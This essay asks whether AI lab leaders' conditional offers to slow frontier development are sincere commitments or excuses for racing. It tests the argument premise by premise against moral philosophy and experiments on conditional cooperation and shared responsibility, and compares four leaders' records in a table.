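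Almost everyone who changed position pointed to events like these. Sanders opened his August letter with AI-designed viruses and models escaping control. Amodei gave two reasons for his September essay, and neither was something another leader had said. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in a post that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) connects his post with the same break-in.

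The March bill is the clearest evidence of influence because it came before all of this. In the summer and autumn, the remarks probably mattered mainly because they gave frightened people something to ask for. Amodei took the phrase "pacing the frontier" from the employees' July statement and linked to it, which shows some influence, but from employees to a chief executive.

### The excuse, premise by premise

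Wright, Sinofsky and Sacks all suspected that the leaders were asking for credit while carrying on. Their suspicion becomes easier to test as an argument that a lab leader could use to justify racing:

1. A joint slowdown would be best.
2. Slowing down alone would not reduce the danger, or would increase it.
3. No joint slowdown is available.
4. So it is permissible to go on at full speed.

The opening premise makes the argument attractive because it lets a leader agree with the critics about the goal, but not every leader accepts that premise. Zuckerberg said that controlling AI tightly would be "abandoning our values", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Someone who holds that view doesn't need an excuse for racing, because he doesn't think racing is wrong.

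The claim that a lab achieves nothing by slowing down on its own is too strong. In Gan's model of three labs, one lab's restraint cut the risk by 18 points. A lab that is ahead can also delay by as much as its lead without being overtaken.

A trailing lab's excuse for racing is weaker than it first appears, because slowing down would give the leader more room to be careful. Suppose lab A would reach a dangerous capability in 12 months and lab B in 15. If B takes an extra month, A can wait four months instead of three without B overtaking it, though A may still choose to arrive in month 12.

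Another version of the argument holds that slowing alone does harm because the careful lab loses its influence. Amodei wrote in November that his "Race to the Top" works better for the leading company, which can pull the others along more forcefully. He also admitted that "being ahead also accelerates the field", but he doesn't estimate the size of either effect. A six-week delay hardly ends Anthropic's influence, and by delaying that long he showed that he didn't believe the strong version of the argument himself.

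**No joint slowdown is available.** Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, defends this premise most systematically. He concludes that AI is harder to control than nuclear, biological and chemical weapons on all eight dimensions he compares, including how easily inspectors can verify compliance, how hard it is for newcomers to enter and how far military and civilian uses overlap. He cites the war in Ukraine, where both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years despite international talks on such weapons.

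However, two countries at war are close to the worst case for cooperation, and American labs are not at war with each other. Dasdan's framework also assumes that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, which is what needed to be established. He notes that the economist Elinor Ostrom found that communities managed shared resources successfully when they were small, had clear boundaries and could monitor each other. The group of American frontier labs is small, and evaluators could help with the monitoring.

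The people who assert the premise also help to make it true. If each of four leaders refuses to start because the other three won't join, each is right about the other three. The endorsements of 12 September made it harder to say that the American labs wouldn't join. It was still easy to say this about China and Zuckerberg, although Fortune (2026) lists Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, among those who signed the July statement.

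Even if both earlier claims were true, they would justify only as much speed as a lab needs to avoid falling behind, not full speed. They also leave out a duty to call for joint action, whether or not the call succeeds. Suppose a boat is sinking offshore and it takes two people to launch the only dinghy. If both stay on the beach, and each explains afterwards that the other wasn't moving, most people would think that each should at least have called out.

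In 2012 the philosopher Robert Goodin argued that people can't excuse themselves by pointing to one another's unwillingness, because each must be willing to act if the others are. By that standard, Hassabis's answer at Davos was part of what he owed, not just public relations. The philosopher Stephanie Collins argues that when people could prevent a harm only by organising, each can have a duty to take steps towards organising. On her view, a leader who says "I would if they would" and then does nothing has not done enough.

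The duty to help bring about a slowdown is heavier for people who can do more. A junior engineer can sign a letter, but Amodei, Altman, Hassabis and Musk can also call each other, fund research on verification, and open their data centres to inspectors.

### "If I don't, someone else will"

Bernard Williams gave philosophy its best-known version of this excuse in 1973. George, a chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, is offered a job developing them. He needs the money, and if he refuses, the job will go to a rival who would pursue the work more zealously. Williams thought a utilitarian would have to tell George to take the job, and that this answer left out something important about George's integrity.

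George does good by being slow. People often defend careful AI labs in his terms, saying that the technology is coming anyway and had better come from people who worry about it. But a lab that joins the frontier because it is more careful, and then works as fast as anyone, is doing George's job as zealously as his rival would have.

In a 1975 paper on the claim that "it makes no difference whether or not I do it", Jonathan Glover was more sympathetic to arguments from consequences but showed how they can go wrong. In his example, a hundred bandits rob a hundred villagers, who each have a bowl of a hundred beans. Each bandit takes one bean from every bowl, so no villager can tell the difference that any one bandit makes, but all the villagers go hungry.

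The excuse that "someone else will" has some force when the risk is misuse of AI, because a rival's careless release already does most of the harm. It is mostly a bad argument when the risk is losing control of AI, because each lab adds to that risk, as each thief adds to the loss in the stolen beans case.

### How people behave in experiments

Many people are conditional cooperators, which counts in the leaders' favour. In 2001 the economists Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr put 44 students in groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens. A student could keep a token or put it in a common pot, where it paid 0.4 to every group member. Each student earned 32 if everyone contributed everything and 20 if nobody contributed, but a student always earned more by keeping a token than by contributing it.

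The students then filled in a schedule of how much they would contribute for every possible average contribution by the other three. The schedule determined the payment for one randomly chosen member of each group. Half of the students gave more when the others gave more, though usually a little less than the others did. About 30% gave nothing regardless of what the others gave, and 14% matched the others up to a point and then cut back.

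A lab leader who claims to be in the first half is making a believable claim about human nature. But the experimenters had students fill in a schedule of how much they would contribute in each case, rather than asking whether they favoured contributing, and held them to it. That is a conditional commitment, and no lab leader has filled in such a schedule.

The small shortfall compounds each round. If everyone starts by giving 20 tokens and then gives 90% of what the others gave in the previous round, contributions fall to about 7 after ten rounds without anybody meaning to cheat. Labs that each match their rivals' restraint slightly less than fully would in the same way drift back to racing.

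Other experiments show that people are less likely to act when they share responsibility. In 1968 the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané had students listen over an intercom to what sounded like another student having a seizure. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the seizure ended. The figure was 62% among those who thought there was one other listener and 31% among those who thought there were four others.

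Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang found something similar with money in 2007. A player could take $6 and leave a stranger $1, or have each of them get $5, and 26% chose the selfish option. When two players shared the decision, and either could guarantee the fair result by choosing it, 65% chose the selfish option.

Björn Bartling and Yagiz Özdemir tested the excuse "if I don't do it, someone else will." People were more inclined to act selfishly when they knew somebody else could, but only where no social norm already marked the selfish act as wrong. This suggests the leaders' remarks could be useful even if they don't reassure rivals. If the heads of all four labs keep saying that full speed is dangerous, their employees may become ashamed of racing and stop accepting the excuse.

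Students with small sums at stake are in a very different position from chief executives with shareholders. The results are better evidence of which excuses come easily to people than of what any lab will do.

### The leaders' best reply

A leader could answer that this criticism makes incompatible demands. Critics want the labs to organise a slowdown, but customers sued when the labs discussed one in public, and when the labs requested a waiver or a law, they were accused of forming a cartel or capturing the regulator. A lab that stopped alone would lose researchers, customers and influence. The leaders have said publicly that they want to go slower, which is more than the heads of most industries do, and two of the companies have stopped something.

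This is a strong reply to anyone who wants a single lab to shut down. It is much weaker against those who ask a lab to publish a schedule of conditions, addressed to governments if lawyers insist, or to accept delays shorter than its lead. Lifland also points out that Amodei seems to think the risks can become "very small" with little help from other countries. If Amodei believes that, he can't also rely heavily on China as the reason for not slowing down at home.

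### Evidence that would separate the two readings

A lab leader who means an offer to slow down wants its condition to be met, while one using the condition as an excuse is relieved when it isn't. The difference should show in whether the leader works to bring the condition about, whether the condition becomes easier or harder as others get closer to meeting it, and what the leader does when they agree.

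| | Work to meet the condition | Direction of the condition | After the others agreed in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | A plan for a standards body, after months of briefings | Easier, from the whole world in January to American labs in July | No announced change in Google's pace |
| Amodei | Evaluators, research on verification and a draft law, but also chip controls that may put China off | Easier for a slowdown, harder for a pause | A six-week delay and 14-day waits |
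| Altman | Support for evaluators and legislation, alongside an automated AI researcher | Unclear, since he stated no condition about rivals | An eleven-day pause after an incident, and an essay without a mechanism |
| Musk | None announced | Unclear, for the same reason | A forecast that Grok 5 would overtake a rival |

Amodei has the best record on conduct and the most mixed record on conditions. In November, just as the idea of a pause was gaining support, he raised objections to it that no agreement with China could resolve. A sceptic will conclude that he tightened his conditions as they came closer to being met, but he had never offered to pause alongside everyone else, as Hassabis had. He had offered to slow down, and on that he moved from waiting for China to delaying a model on his own.

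Hassabis gained credit for supporting limits while asking little of Google. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reported that he endorsed British prime minister Andy Burnham's call for global action on 30 November, the same day that Anthropic and OpenAI published their essays. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, treated all three statements as pleas for strict limits, although only Anthropic's came with a limit on the company itself.

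Some evidence suggests that Altman's remarks help the case for a pause, and some suggests that they excuse racing. There is hardly any evidence that Musk's remarks help. But silence is weak evidence, and if a leader never stated a condition for slowing down, no one can show that they later changed it.

Upcoming decisions about waiting periods will be better tests. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and recommends 60 to 90 days. If OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted 60 days and Anthropic stayed at 14, or said it also needed xAI and two Chinese labs to join, its condition that rivals slow down too would be better explained as an excuse. If Anthropic followed them to 60 days within weeks, it would be hard to keep arguing that the condition was only for show.
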